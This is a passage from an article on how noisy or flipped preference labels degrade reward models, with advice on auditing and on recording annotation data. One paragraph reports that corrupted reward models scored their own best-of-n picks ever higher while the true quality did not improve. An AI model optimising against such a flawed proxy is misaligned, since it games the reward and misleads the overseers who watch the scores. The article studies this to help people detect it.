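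The smaller model changed its preference on about 11% of the test pairs, although its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. This means about 6% of the pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would not see them.

To test how flipped labels affect the choice of answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A corrupted reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the uncorrupted one then scored that answer. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the selected answers improved on a random choice, and at 50% they were no better. Yet every corrupted model gave its own selections higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a team watching those scores would have thought the answers were getting better. The uncorrupted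 model had learned from Anthropic's original labels, which contain mistakes of their own, so the test measures only the damage added by flipping labels.

Which labels were wrong also mattered. Wu flipped 30% of labels in two further ways, choosing the pairs with the widest score gaps in one and the narrowest in the other. Flipping the narrow-gap pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both kinds of reward model. The smaller model's preference changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the wide-gap pairs were flipped and 20% when the flips were random.

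Annotators are also least sure about close pairs, so Wu considers real mistakes more harmful than the usual experiments with random flips suggest. But the experiment reversed the label on every close pair it selected, whereas an annotator who guesses gets only about half of them wrong. The result is therefore more relevant to annotators with a consistent habit, such as choosing the longer answer whenever two seem equally good.

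### Auditing more than accuracy

Accuracy is even less informative when the same annotators label the training and test pairs. If they wrongly believe that boiled eggs keep for three weeks, a reward model that has learned the same mistake will score well. An audit therefore needs a separate set of pairs with gold labels checked by experts, including many close pairs and many with errors that annotators tend to miss.

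Each time a new batch of labels arrives, the team can retrain the reward model and compare it with the previous version on this set. Besides accuracy, it should record the average gap between the two responses' scores and how many of the model's preferences have changed. It should also train the reward model twice on the same data with different random seeds to see how much change is normal. A narrower gap is a reason to check the new labels, but it isn't necessarily a fault, since honest disagreement also narrows it.

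A stronger correlation between the reward model's scores and response length is another useful warning of noisy labels. In Wu's experiment, this correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% flipped and 0.29 with 30% flipped. The reward model relied more on length as the labels became less informative.

Someone should also read a random sample of pairs in the exact form that goes into training. Wu reports that people found a scoring bug in UltraFeedback only when they inspected the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. If a tenth of the labels are obviously wrong, a sample of 50 will contain at least one 99.5% of the time. Reading the sample will show whether a program has swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" columns, but it won't reveal subtle errors.

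### The record a dataset should carry

Later users can reconsider these decisions only if they have the original labels. Zhang and colleagues, for example, could study disagreement only because the individual annotators' labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had been kept.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every annotator's label on every pair, under a code instead of a name | Combining the votes in another way, or finding a minority taste |
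| Strength, ties, "cannot judge" and stated confidence, as the annotator gave them | Separating close calls from missing knowledge |
| Date, guideline version, position of each answer and any AI help shown | Finding the labels affected by a changed rule, a side habit or a misleading hint |
| Each annotator's results on known-answer pairs and repeats, with the number attempted | Setting weights, and seeing how uncertain they are |
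| Which pairs, labels and annotators were dropped, and why | Checking whether a filter removed errors or opinions |
| Agreement before and after filtering, and the rule for combining labels | Comparing the dataset with others |
| Corrections made after release | Working out which trained models used faulty labels |

Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend publishing the results of consistency checks with the data. A few codes and dates for each label are easy to store during the work but often impossible to reconstruct afterwards. Dropped items should go into a separate file with their labels intact. If the project lead later decides that Tom's liking for friendly answers was a matter of taste rather than a mistake, his labels can go back into the training data without anyone paying for them again.
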